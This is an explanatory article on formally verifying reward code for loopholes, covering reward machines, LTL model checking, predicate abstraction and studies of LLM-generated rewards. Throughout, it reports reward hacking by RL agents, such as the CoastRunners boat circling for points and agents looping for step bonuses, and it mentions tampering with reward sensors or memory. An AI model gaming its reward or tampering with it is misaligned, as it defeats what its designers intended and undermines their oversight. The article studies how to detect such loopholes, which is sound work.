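# Can reward specifications written as code be formally checked for loopholes?

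## Reward programs, temporal logic and model checking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, by trial and error, which actions earn the most reward. In most applications, the reward is a number computed by a piece of code, called a reward program, from what has just happened. For decades people wrote these programs by hand; since about 2023 large language models have written them too. Formal verification, an older and separate field, uses mathematical logic to prove that a program behaves as its specification requires. A reward program can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Because it is code, it may be possible to translate it into a form that a computer can check exhaustively for such loopholes before anyone trains a system on it.

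### What a learner maximises

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), a reward function r(s,a,s′) and a discount factor γ. A state is a full description of one moment, such as the positions of a robot and every object near it. At each step the learner picks an action, the world moves to a new state according to the transition probabilities, and the reward function returns a number. The policy is the learner's rule for picking actions, and its return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

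The discounted sum depends only on the rewards received and the discount factor γ, not on the task's name, the comments in the code or the designer's idea of a good outcome. Suppose a race pays 10 points at a finish line ten steps away, while a buoy beside the track pays 1 point every fourth step to a boat that circles it. With γ = 0.99, finishing yields a discounted total of about 9.0 and circling forever about 24.4, so the best policy never finishes. With γ = 0.9, the totals are about 3.5 and 1.9, so the best policy finishes the race. Whether this reward program is exploitable therefore depends on γ, which is not part of the program.

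OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case, in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. OpenAI proposed learning from demonstrations, using human feedback, and transferring experience from similar games. These remedies add to the written reward or replace it, and none involves analysing its rules.

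DeepMind (2020) later explained the episode as a case of reward shaping, which means rewarding intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. One kind of shaping avoids this problem by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a whole run the added terms cancel in pairs, and for γ below 1 and bounded Φ only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts there gets the same constant, so circling earns nothing extra. This guarantee about reward code can be proved with algebra, without any training. But it only ensures that shaping keeps the best policies of the original reward, and in CoastRunners the designers never wrote down the original reward, which was for finishing.

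### How language models came to write reward code

Writing rewards by hand is slow and the results are often poor. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. The Eureka system instead gives GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a sentence describing the task, and GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python. Eureka trains a policy on each candidate that runs, measures each policy with a separate task score, and adds the best candidate to the prompt with a summary of how each component of its reward changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 more. With five rounds in each of five independent runs, it writes up to 400 reward programs for one task. The best programs outperformed expert-written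 rewards on 83% of 29 robotics tasks.

One of the programs that Ma and colleagues print rewards a robot hand for turning an object to a target orientation. It adds a term for rotation and a term for keeping the fingertips close, and subtracts 0.2 times an "angular velocity penalty". For a speed v above 0.5 that penalty is exp(−5(v − 0.5)), and below 0.5 it is zero. The term works backwards. At a speed of 0.51 it costs the policy about 0.19, and at 1.5 it costs about 0.001, so fast spinning is nearly free. A program with this flaw can still win the selection if the task score does not register speed. Yet the statement "the penalty never falls as the speed rises" is precise, and a few lines of algebra refute it without a single training run. (How often generated code contains such faults is an empirical matter.)

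*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) works like Eureka but uses human feedback in place of the task score. GPT-4 receives a goal in plain language and a compact Python description of the environment, then writes dense reward code, which gives reward at intermediate steps as well as at the end. Running the code in an interpreter to catch syntax and runtime errors reduces the error rate from 10% to near zero. A policy then trains on the reward, and a user watches videos of the result and asks for changes. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as those trained on expert-written rewards, or better. When the instruction was to make a four-legged robot lie down, the first policy left it lying the wrong way up, and one sentence of feedback corrected this. The people who gave feedback saw the videos and the learning curve but not the code.

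Both systems choose reward programs by the results of training on them, and neither proves anything about the programs themselves. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot verifiers, describes this whole family of model-written rules as either ranked by a task metric or tested only for execution. Such evidence is about the reward and the learner together. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward may perform very differently under different training settings. A loophole that one training run misses may therefore turn up in a longer run or with a better algorithm. The task score can also miss qualities that people value. In a test with a simulated humanoid, most of 20 users preferred a runner whose reward had come from written human feedback over the one with the best automatic score. The preferred runner was a bit slower, but its gait was safer and more stable.

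### Statements about sequences

Proving something about behaviour requires a language that describes it exactly. Such a language is built from propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the world. For example, let k mean "the agent holds the key", d "the door is open", g "the agent is at the goal" and c "the agent is touching a wall". The labelling function is the code that takes what happened in a step and returns the set of propositions that are now true. An entire run of the system then becomes a sequence of these sets, such as {}, {}, {k}, {k, d}, and so on.

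Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) describe these sequences. LTL has the ordinary connectives (and, or, not, if–then) and a few operators for time, which Vardi defines in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* as follows.

| Operator | True at step i when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next, X φ | φ is true at step i + 1 | X d: at the next step the door is open |
| eventually, F φ | φ is true at step i or at some later step | F g: sooner or later the agent is at the goal |
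| always, G φ | φ is true at step i and at every later step | G ¬c: the agent never touches a wall |
| until, φ U ψ | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ at every step from i up to j − 1 | ¬d U k: the door stays shut until the agent has the key |

The operators can be nested. G(k → F d) means that whenever the agent holds the key, the door is open then or at some later time. Some of these formulas differ from their everyday English readings. An agent that stands still forever leaves the door shut, and most people would say that it had followed the rule in the last row. But it violates ¬d U k, because "until" in LTL also requires the agent to hold the key eventually. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, in *Model Checking*, distinguish safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good does. "Until" in this form combines the two.

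LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, but training episodes end. Vardi handles this by treating a finished run as one that repeats its last state forever. Another version of the logic describes finite sequences. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the plans of language-model agents because a plan is a finite list of actions.

### Automata and reward machines

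A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It has an alphabet of symbols, a finite set of states, one or more initial states, a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. Here each symbol is a set of true propositions. The automaton accepts a finite sequence if some run over it ends in an accepting state. A Büchi automaton is the variant for infinite sequences. Because these have no end, it accepts one if some run passes through accepting states infinitely often. Vardi shows that for every LTL formula there is a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it, and the whole method of checking depends on this result.

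A reward machine is an automaton that outputs rewards. In its simple form, Toro Icarte and colleagues define it by a finite set U of states, an initial state u₀, a set of terminal states, a function δᵤ that maps a state and a set of true propositions to the next state, and a function δᵣ that maps the same pair to a numerical reward. The task "fetch the key, open the door, reach the goal" takes three states and a terminal one. The machine starts in u₀, moves to u₁ when the agent fetches the key (k becomes true), and moves to u₂ when the agent then opens the door (d becomes true). If the agent reaches the goal (g becomes true) while the machine is in u₂, the machine outputs a reward of 1 and stops. All other steps give a reward of 0, including reaching the goal square while the machine is in u₀.

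The reward therefore depends on history, which an ordinary reward function of the current step cannot express. Treating the pair (s, u) of world state and machine state as the state of a larger decision process makes standard learning methods applicable again. A machine with one state can express any reward that depends only on the current step. One of several limits on translating code into reward machines is that they cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a room.

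Language models can write reward machines. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write them, along with labelling functions in Python, for grid worlds with keys and doors. A second model criticised each draft, and a person could approve or correct it. *ARM-FM* describes reward machines as more "verifiable" than a single block of reward code, because a reward machine is a finite automaton, which is the kind of input a model checker takes.

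### How model checking works

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether every behaviour of a finite model satisfies a formula. Suppose a variant of the key-and-door machine gives a bonus of 0.1 to speed up learning when the agent picks up the key and the machine moves from u₀ to u₁. If the agent drops the key, the machine moves back to u₀, because the door will not open without the key. The designer intends the agent to receive the bonus at most once. If b means "the machine has just given the key bonus", this property is G(b → X G ¬b), which means that after one bonus there is never another.

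The model is a graph whose nodes are the pairs (s, u), each with a flag for whether the last step gave the bonus. An arrow goes from one node to another if some action has a nonzero probability of leading from the first to the second. The check then runs as follows.

1. Negate the formula. The negation is F(b ∧ X F b), "at some point the bonus comes, and at some later point it comes again".
2. Build an automaton for the negation. Three states are enough, for no bonus so far, one bonus, and two or more. The last is the accepting state, and once there the automaton stays there.
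3. Combine the automaton with the model, so that both advance together. Each state of this product records where the agent is, where the reward machine is and how many bonuses there have been.
4. Search the product for an accepting path, that is, a path from the start to an accepting state that lies on a cycle, so that a run can pass through it forever.
5. If there is such a path, return it as a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds.

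In this case the search immediately finds a counterexample, in which the agent picks up the key, puts it down and picks it up again. If the author deletes the arrow from u₁ back to u₀, the search finds no counterexample, which proves that none exists. *Automated Channel Fault Analysis with Tofu* (2026) describes the same method for a quite different subject, so the method is standard and not specific to rewards. The method negates the formula first because, as Vardi explains, turning the formula into an automaton and then complementing the automaton would cause a doubly exponential blow-up in its size, while putting "not" in front of the formula adds almost nothing. The running time then grows linearly with the size of the model and exponentially with the length of the formula, which is usually short.

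Each test follows only one path through the graph, and there are infinitely many paths. But they all run through the same finite set of nodes and arrows, so a search of the graph settles the question for every path, and therefore for every policy, including those that no training run would ever find. Bounded model checking falls between testing and a full search because it looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length. Emerson and colleagues report that one such search took 69 seconds to find a 37-step bug in a circuit with 9,510 memory elements. If it had found nothing, the circuit could still have had a longer bug.

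The drawback of this wide coverage is that a counterexample shows a violation is possible, but not that it earns more reward than doing the task as intended. Showing that for the faulty key machine takes a separate calculation. With γ = 0.99 and an agent already beside the key, endlessly picking up and dropping the key earns a discounted return of about 5, while fetching it once and reaching the goal earns at most 1.1, so the violation is a loophole. If the bonus had been 0.001, the same counterexample would have described something no well-trained policy would do.

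The proof is also about the model, so it applies to the real system only if the model is faithful. For large systems, even building the model is hard, because the number of states multiplies with every component. An n-bit counter alone has 2ⁿ states, and Emerson and colleagues call this state explosion the major problem of the field. Compact symbolic representations allow more than 10¹²⁰ states to be handled for some systems, and abstraction, which leaves out details irrelevant to the property, allows even more. The simulated hand in Eureka, however, has continuous positions and velocities, so there is no finite graph to search until someone decides which differences between states to ignore.

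## What counts as a loophole in reward code

The faulty key bonus was worth exploiting when it was set to 0.1 but not when it was set to 0.001, so a definition of "loophole" has to cover return as well as behaviour. Let R be a reward program, M an environment model, γ a discount factor and φ an intended property, such as "the agent gets the key bonus at most once". R has a loophole with respect to φ in M if some policy with the highest expected return under R and γ can produce a run in M that violates φ.

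We can't tell whether reward code has a loophole until all of these ingredients are specified, and published work often omits some of them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications and examined the reward functions of ten closely. Only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and time step length. For the other nine, Knox's team had to write to the researchers for details.

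The word "some" in the definition means that a tie between best policies can count as a loophole. A driving reward with no term for passenger comfort scores a smooth trip the same as a rough one that takes equally long. If driving smoothly and driving roughly are both best policies, training may produce either, and the program has a loophole with respect to "the ride is smooth". The problem is worse if every best policy violates φ, because perfect training then guarantees the violation.

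A definition that considers only policies with the highest return is too strict in practice, because training rarely finds the exact optimum. Suppose a robot arm slides a puck towards a target, and the reward at each step is minus the distance between them. The best policy puts the puck on the target, but one that always leaves it a centimetre outside earns almost the same return and fails every time. Widening the definition to all policies within some ε of the best return would include this case, but it would also include a policy that behaves perfectly except for a one-in-a-million lapse. The wider definition therefore also needs a threshold for how probable a violation must be before it counts.

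Knox and colleagues use the term "learnable loopholes" in much the same sense. They object to "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because they think it is unfair to blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward. In their test, the designer takes a recorded run that contains the bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the returns of the two runs. If the original run earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. The test takes little effort, but it can only be used after someone has seen the behaviour.

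### Faults that are not loopholes

Reward code can contain many errors without any policy gaining reward from them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes two reward functions that the language model Claude Haiku wrote for a grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The earlier function sets the variable `goal_reached` to false and never changes it, although a penalty for slowness depends on it. Because the episode ends at the goal anyway, the mistake's only effect is to reduce the final step's reward by 0.02 when the agent arrives late.

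The later function, which Haiku wrote after several rounds of revision, records how far to the right the agent has walked. Wang and colleagues list this record among the improvements, as a guide to exploration, but the printed code never uses it to compute reward, so it is dead code. An agent trained on the function still reached the goal in 99% of episodes. Simple program analysis would find both faults, but neither is a loophole.

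A reward can also be free of loopholes but too sparse to learn from. When the only reward in this grid world was at the goal, the learner succeeded in 2.3% of episodes at the end of training because it rarely reached the goal by chance. The best policy under that reward is still the intended one, so a check on best policies would correctly pass the program. A low success rate is therefore not in itself evidence of a loophole.

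Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe tampering as corrupting the process that generates the reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the reward. Analysis of a program's text cannot rule this out, because it assumes that the program runs as written. They add that the boundary is somewhat imprecise. If the state includes the sensor and the memory, tampering is part of the modelled behaviour, and a reward function can in principle penalise it. But a model that contains only keys, doors and walls leaves out the memory, so a reward function defined on that model cannot penalise interference with it.

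### Steps, trajectories and best policies

A check on reward code can establish claims of quite different strength.

| Claim about | Example | What a proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| single steps | the reward is negative whenever the speed exceeds the limit | the code |
| whole trajectories | every lawful trip earns more than every trip with speeding | the code, the discount factor and the possible sequences of states |
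| best policies | no policy with the highest return ever speeds | all of the above and the transition probabilities |

Claims about single steps are the easiest to prove and the easiest to overinterpret. Suppose a car on a road 19 cells long moves one cell per step at the speed limit and two cells per step above it. The reward program returns −0.5 for any step above the limit; otherwise it returns 100 on arrival and 0 elsewhere. The reward is therefore negative on every speeding step. With γ = 0.99, a lawful car arrives on step 19 and earns 83.5. A car that speeds for nine steps and slows down for the last one arrives on step 10 and earns 87.0 (91.4 minus 4.3 in penalties), so the best policy is to speed on nine steps out of ten. If the penalty is 1 instead of 0.5, the same trip earns 82.7 and the lawful car earns more. Speeding steps have a negative reward in both programs, so proving that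 they do does not show that the best policy obeys the limit.

The backwards speed penalty that GPT-4 wrote for the simulated robot hand can be read the same way. It breaks a sensible rule about single steps, but it is a loophole only if at least one optimal policy spins too fast, and we can't tell that from the code alone.

Claims about trajectories compare one run with another. Knox and colleagues applied a very simple comparison to published driving rewards: is it better to leave the car parked, or to drive and crash halfway to the destination? They could calculate the answer for nine of their ten closely studied reward functions, and seven preferred the crash. The calculation required no training. (It ignored discounting, which they consider correct for tasks that end, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards during training.)

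When outcomes are uncertain, a correct ranking of trajectories does not settle which policy is best, because each policy can produce different trajectories with different probabilities. Suppose a crash earns −50, staying parked 0 and a successful trip 10. The order is right, but driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox's team calculated this break-even point for the nine published rewards. Even under the strictest, driving would beat staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world standards do not apply to it. If nothing is left to chance and the starting state is fixed, each policy produces exactly one trajectory, so ranking the trajectories also ranks the policies.

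Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic crash penalty can teach an agent that starts out driving badly never to leave the parking space. They propose starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value. If the penalty is raised this way, the final reward would be the one to check, and the temporary versions would count as part of the training method.

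### Is there a reward without any loopholes?

So far someone has always supplied the property φ. It would be more convenient to certify that a reward program has no loopholes at all, whatever the designer may care about. Skalse and colleagues studied a closely related problem. Let R₁ be the true reward function, which captures everything that matters to the designer, and R₂ the proxy that the learner actually maximises. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under each. The two are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

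J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, they are unhackable, and an improvement on the proxy can never make things worse in truth.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. If the robot can also decide by coin toss whether to clean a room, the first proxy becomes hackable too, although neither its reward function nor the owner's has changed. Under that proxy, cleaning just the attic with probability one half is worth 0.5 and cleaning just the kitchen for certain is worth 0, while to the owner they are worth 0.5 and 1.

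In general, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case, a constant function, but the theorem also allows the second, which occurs, for example, when one function is double the other.

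The reason is geometric. For each state s and action a, let F(s,a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. These counts are the coordinates of a point that represents the policy. The policy's return is the sum of R(s,a)F(s,a) over all states and actions, so a reward function R defines a direction, and the return measures how far the point lies along it. If two reward functions have different directions, then from any point with free space on all sides, a small step can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. The policies at the two ends of that step are the π and π′ of the definition. Stochastic policies have this free space because their probabilities can shift slightly in any direction.

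Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies under two natural restrictions on the set of policies. The first keeps only policies whose return is within ε of the best, on the ground that a good learner will not end up with the others. The second keeps only policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. Both sets still contain the free space that the theorem requires.

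Finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment, are different. Over such a set, for any reward function there is another that is unhackable with it, is not constant, and ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, two reward functions that each rank one above the other must either agree or conflict. The result guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that a given reward program is one. The deterministic case also leaves out popular learning algorithms, which train stochastic policies.

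The theorem rules out the most ambitious kind of certification for reward code, a proof that it has no loopholes of any kind over all stochastic policies. Such code would have to rank the policies exactly as the true reward does, or else give them all the same value, which provides no training signal. Proving that the rankings match would require writing down the true reward, and then no proxy would be needed. A claim that reward code is free of loopholes therefore has to specify a property or a set of policies.

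Hackability and loopholes can each occur without the other. Suppose the owner values the three rooms at 1, 1.5 and 3, while the proxy gives 1 for each. The pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen and the owner does not. But the best policy under the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is also what the owner wants most, so there is no loophole with respect to "every room gets cleaned". A program that always returns 0, on the other hand, is unhackable when paired with any reward function. Every policy is a best policy under it, so it has a loophole with respect to every property the agent can break.

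*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that knowing two reward functions are hackable does not tell us whether the trained policy does good or harm. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". The definition treats behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward as just as much of a problem as the reverse, even though a robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

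*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition based on a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters, as average speed correlates with short commutes. Reward hacking then means that the best policy under the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is closer to the idea of a loophole because it concerns what the best policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that its repaired rewards are not hackable. Under the stricter definition, almost no proxy could be proved unhackable. But both definitions require a true reward function, which a designer with a sentence of instructions and a page of generated Python does not have. A property such as "the agent never drives through a red light" is much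 easier to write down.

The environment model needs the same care as the property. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that an error in the model can reverse the ranking of two policies, just as an error in the reward can, and gives a formula for how large the reversal can be. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return exceeds 100. If the model's transition probabilities for any state and action are off by at most 0.001 in total variation distance (the largest error in the probability of any set of next states), the formula gives a limit of about 9. One policy then cannot score over 9 points higher than another in the model and over 9 points lower in the real environment, but smaller reversals remain possible. A proof that lawful driving scores a point or two higher in the model therefore does not establish that it scores higher on the road.

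### Generated reward code under the definition

Wang and colleagues provide the richest evidence on what goes wrong in generated reward code. They gave Claude Haiku a description of an environment and asked for a Python function that adds helpful intermediate rewards to the environment's own. The function receives the data of each step and a small store of variables that lasts for the episode, so it can give a bonus just once per episode. In the iterative version, an agent first trains for 500 trial episodes. If it succeeds in fewer than 95% of them, Haiku receives its code with the success rate, the mean reward and any automatic warnings, and writes a new version, up to three times. Full training then lasts 3,000 episodes. The experiments covered nine grid worlds and four continuous-control tasks, mostly with ten random seeds each. The table gives the average success rate over the last 100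 episodes in four of the grid worlds.

| Grid world | No added reward | First generated function | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the last two worlds, the generated rewards did worse than no added reward at all. In DoorKey-8×8, the first functions tended to work either very well or hardly at all (the standard deviation was 47 points). The team then trained agents on each of five functions with each of five seeds. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (interval 66% to 100%), which is encouraging for inspecting code before training, at least in this world. In KeyCorridor, the estimate was 50% (interval 0% to 90%).

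Wang and colleagues found two recurring faults in Haiku's first attempts. Some functions gave a reward at every step, which they call reward flooding. Others misread the environment or its interface, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. Rewards too weak to guide the agent were rarer, and hard to distinguish from failures of the training itself. The audit was qualitative, so it does not measure how often generated reward code is faulty. The misreadings depended on the prompt. Once the prompt listed every action and every available field, simple automatic checks found no invalid actions or undocumented fields in any of the functions evaluated, whether written by Haiku or by one of two stronger models.

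The audit also doesn't establish how many of the faulty functions had loopholes. Misreading the interface may create one, for example if a bonus tied by mistake to "turn left" rewards an agent for spinning on the spot, but it may also just tie a bonus to an event that never occurs. The clearest candidate for a loophole is a function for DoorKey-8×8 that gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high reward but reaching the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Circling may have been the best policy under that function or just one the learner got stuck in, depending on the discount factor and the length of the episode.

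The earlier of the two printed functions shows how small the difference can be between a reward function with a loophole and one without. It gives 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, once each. Wang and colleagues count it as a case of flooding because it also gives 0.01 for every step on which the agent carries the key and the door is still shut. If the agent is at the door with the key, ten steps from a goal that gives about 1, then opening the door now is worth about 0.25 + 0.99¹⁰, or 1.15, with γ = 0.99, the value used in training. Waiting one step adds 0.01 but reduces the value of everything that follows by 1%, or 0.0115. Waiting is therefore slightly worse, and the best policy is to go through the door without delay.

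With γ = 0.999, the same wait lowers the return by about 0.001, and an agent following the best policy waits with the key until a penalty for slowness begins in the last fifth of the episode. It still reaches the goal. The program would have a loophole if the intent is "the agent opens the door as soon as it can", but not if it is "the agent reaches the goal". In the actual trial the agent succeeded only 29% of the time, so with γ = 0.99 the problem was probably that the reward was hard to learn from.

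The automatic warnings in these experiments could not make such distinctions. One flagged reward hacking whenever a trial's mean reward was above 0.5 and its success rate was below 20%. Wang and colleagues describe this rule as a heuristic and "not proof of reward hacking". It would have missed the function just discussed, whose success rate was above 20%. It can also be triggered when nothing is wrong with the reward. The later printed function gives 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door, so an agent that has learned both and reaches the goal one time in ten averages about 0.6 and triggers the warning, although it may just need more training. In a test with only three seeds, switching the rule off raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, which suggests that false alarms had been prompting Haiku to rewrite functions that worked.

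The worst false alarms came from two simulated locomotion tasks, a two-legged runner and a one-legged hopper. These tasks have no success signal, so the recorded success rate was always zero while the mean reward was around 2,000. The warning appeared in every round, and Haiku kept responding by removing parts of the reward that had been helping. Wang's team then replaced the rule with one based on whether the return is rising or falling. The false alarms stopped, but the revised rewards still did no better than Haiku's first attempts.

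## Turning a reward program into an automaton

Wang's automatic warnings were based on training results rather than the code, so they flagged slow learning as reward hacking. A model checker can examine the reward program itself, but it takes automata as input, not Python, so someone must first translate the program. This translation is mechanical for many short reward functions.

### A worked example

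The following reward function is for the grid world with a key and a door. It gives 0.2 the first time the agent has the key, 0.3 the first time the door is open, and 0.02 for every step forward. The argument `step` describes what has just happened, and `memory` is a dictionary that is empty at the start of each episode.

```python
def reward(step, memory):
    r = 0.0
    if step["has_key"] and "key_paid" not in memory:
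        memory["key_paid"] = True
        r += 0.2
    if step["door_open"] and "door_paid" not in memory:
        memory["door_paid"] = True
        r += 0.3
    if step["moved_forward"]:
        r += 0.02
    return r
```

The translation takes four steps.

1. List everything the function stores between calls. Here that is two flags, each present or absent, so the dictionary has four possible contents. Each of these becomes a state of the automaton, and the empty dictionary becomes the initial state.
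2. List the facts about the current step that the function tests. Each becomes a proposition: k for "the agent has the key", d for "the door is open" and f for "the agent moved forward".
3. Run the function once for every state and every combination of true and false propositions, which makes 4 × 8 = 32 runs. The dictionary after the run gives the next state, and the returned number becomes the reward on that transition.
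4. Merge the transitions that differ only in propositions that make no difference.

The result is a reward machine with four states.

| State | If the step has | Next state | Reward without f | Reward with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, nothing paid | neither k nor d | u₀ | 0 | 0.02 |
| u₀ | k only | u₁ | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| u₀ | d only | u₂ | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| u₀ | k and d | u₃ | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| u₁, key paid | no d | u₁ | 0 | 0.02 |
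| u₁ | d | u₃ | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| u₂, door paid | no k | u₂ | 0 | 0.02 |
| u₂ | k | u₃ | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| u₃, both paid | anything | u₃ | 0 | 0.02 |

The machine and the function return the same rewards for every sequence of steps. Some rows describe events that cannot happen in the environment. For example, if the door stays locked until the agent has the key, the machine never enters u₂, although the code allows it. A translator can leave such rows in, because the model checker runs the machine together with the environment model and never reaches them. Every state also has a loop that gives a reward of 0.02 for a step forward, and a graph search can find such loops automatically.

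Haiku's functions added their rewards to the environment's own, so a complete translation of a function like this one would also have to include the environment's reward for reaching the goal.

### Which programs translate exactly

The procedure is exact if the stored memory has finitely many possible contents, the propositions determine the result of every test in the code, and each outcome returns a fixed number. A function without loops always finishes, so it is straightforward to run on every case. No method can translate every Python program, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. That limit seldom matters for reward code, which has to return a number at every step of training.

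The automaton's size is a more common problem. Suppose the function also counts steps, so that it can penalise slowness, and an episode lasts at most 500 steps. The translation is still exact, but the counter has 501 possible values, so the automaton grows from four states to 2,004.

*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) uses a definition of reward machines in which each state outputs a reward function of the current step instead of a fixed number. A term such as "minus the distance to the cup" can then stay in the machine as a formula, but the checker has to handle the arithmetic.

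Other features of reward code require an approximation. The code may store a real number, such as the smallest distance so far, or a counter with no upper limit. It may read the force on a fingertip from a physics simulator, which calculates it outside the reward function. Or it may call a neural network that judges from a camera image whether a cup is upright. For the simulator and the network, the simplest solution is to treat the output as an unknown input that could take any value at any step. The automaton then includes every sequence of values that could occur, but also many that could not.

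### Predicate abstraction and its errors

Stored real numbers need more care. Suppose a robot's gripper starts 30 cm from a cup, and the reward function pays for progress:

```python
if memory["best"] - dist >= 0.01:
    r += 0.1
    memory["best"] = dist
```

Here `dist` is the current distance in metres and `best` starts at 0.30. Each time the function gives a reward, it lowers `best` by at least a centimetre. Distance can't be negative, so the function can give at most 30 rewards.

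Predicate abstraction replaces the numbers with the truth values of a few chosen statements about them, called predicates. The translator works out which combinations of truth values can follow which, and these combinations become the states of a finite model. Suppose the only predicate is "the gripper is at least 1 cm closer than `best`". It becomes false after each reward, but from most positions the gripper can move another centimetre and make it true again. The model doesn't record how much distance is left, so it contains a loop that gives a reward of 0.1 forever. A checker would report that loop as a fault. Replaying the counterexample in the real program shows that this is a false alarm, because the 31st reward would require a negative distance.

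Adding predicates that record which centimetre `best` lies in, from 30 down to 0, removes the loop, because every reward now moves the model down by at least one centimetre. Some tools choose the extra predicates automatically by analysing why a counterexample failed, a method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

A model of this kind is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every behaviour of the real program and possibly others. If the model has no violation, neither does the program, but a violation found in the model may not occur in the program. An under-approximation contains only real behaviours, but not all of them, so any violation found in it is real, but it can miss others. If the programmer had compared `dist` with the previous distance instead of the best one, the agent could collect 0.1 repeatedly by approaching the cup and backing away. A model built from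 recordings of ten successful grasps, in which the gripper only approaches, would not contain this loop. Bounded model checking also under-approximates, since it leaves out all runs longer than the chosen length.

An over-approximation alone cannot rule out loopholes, because a loophole is defined by comparing the returns of different policies. If the model wrongly lets the agent jump straight to the goal, a policy that behaves as intended appears to earn more than it really can. This hides the loophole when a circling policy is the true optimum but no longer looks like the best one. A proof that there is no loophole needs an upper limit on what any violating policy can earn, which an over-approximation provides, and a lower limit on what some compliant policy earns, which has to come from behaviour known to be real. If violating policies can earn at most 0.8 and one compliant policy certainly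 earns 0.9, no best policy violates the property. If the upper limit is 1.1, the question remains open until someone refines the model.

### When a solver can handle the numbers

If the arithmetic is simple, predicates may be unnecessary. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a list of logical and arithmetical constraints and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that no such values exist. To check the progress bonus, we give the solver the constraints best ≥ 0, dist ≥ 0, best − dist ≥ 0.01, new_best = dist and new_best > best − 0.01. The solver proves that no values meet them all, so every award of the bonus lowers `best` by at least 0.01. The limit of 30 awards follows by division.

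Each path through a reward function without loops becomes one such list of constraints. If the constraints contain only sums, comparisons and multiplication by constants, solvers can in principle always reach an answer. Constraints with products of real variables, as in a squared distance, are also decidable but can take far longer to solve. If they include exponentials or trigonometric functions, which are common in rewards for robots, a solver may return "unknown". The backwards speed penalty that GPT-4 wrote contains an exponential, but it is still easy to refute by evaluating it at two speeds. Proving that a corrected version never falls as speed increases might require telling the solver that the exponential function always rises.

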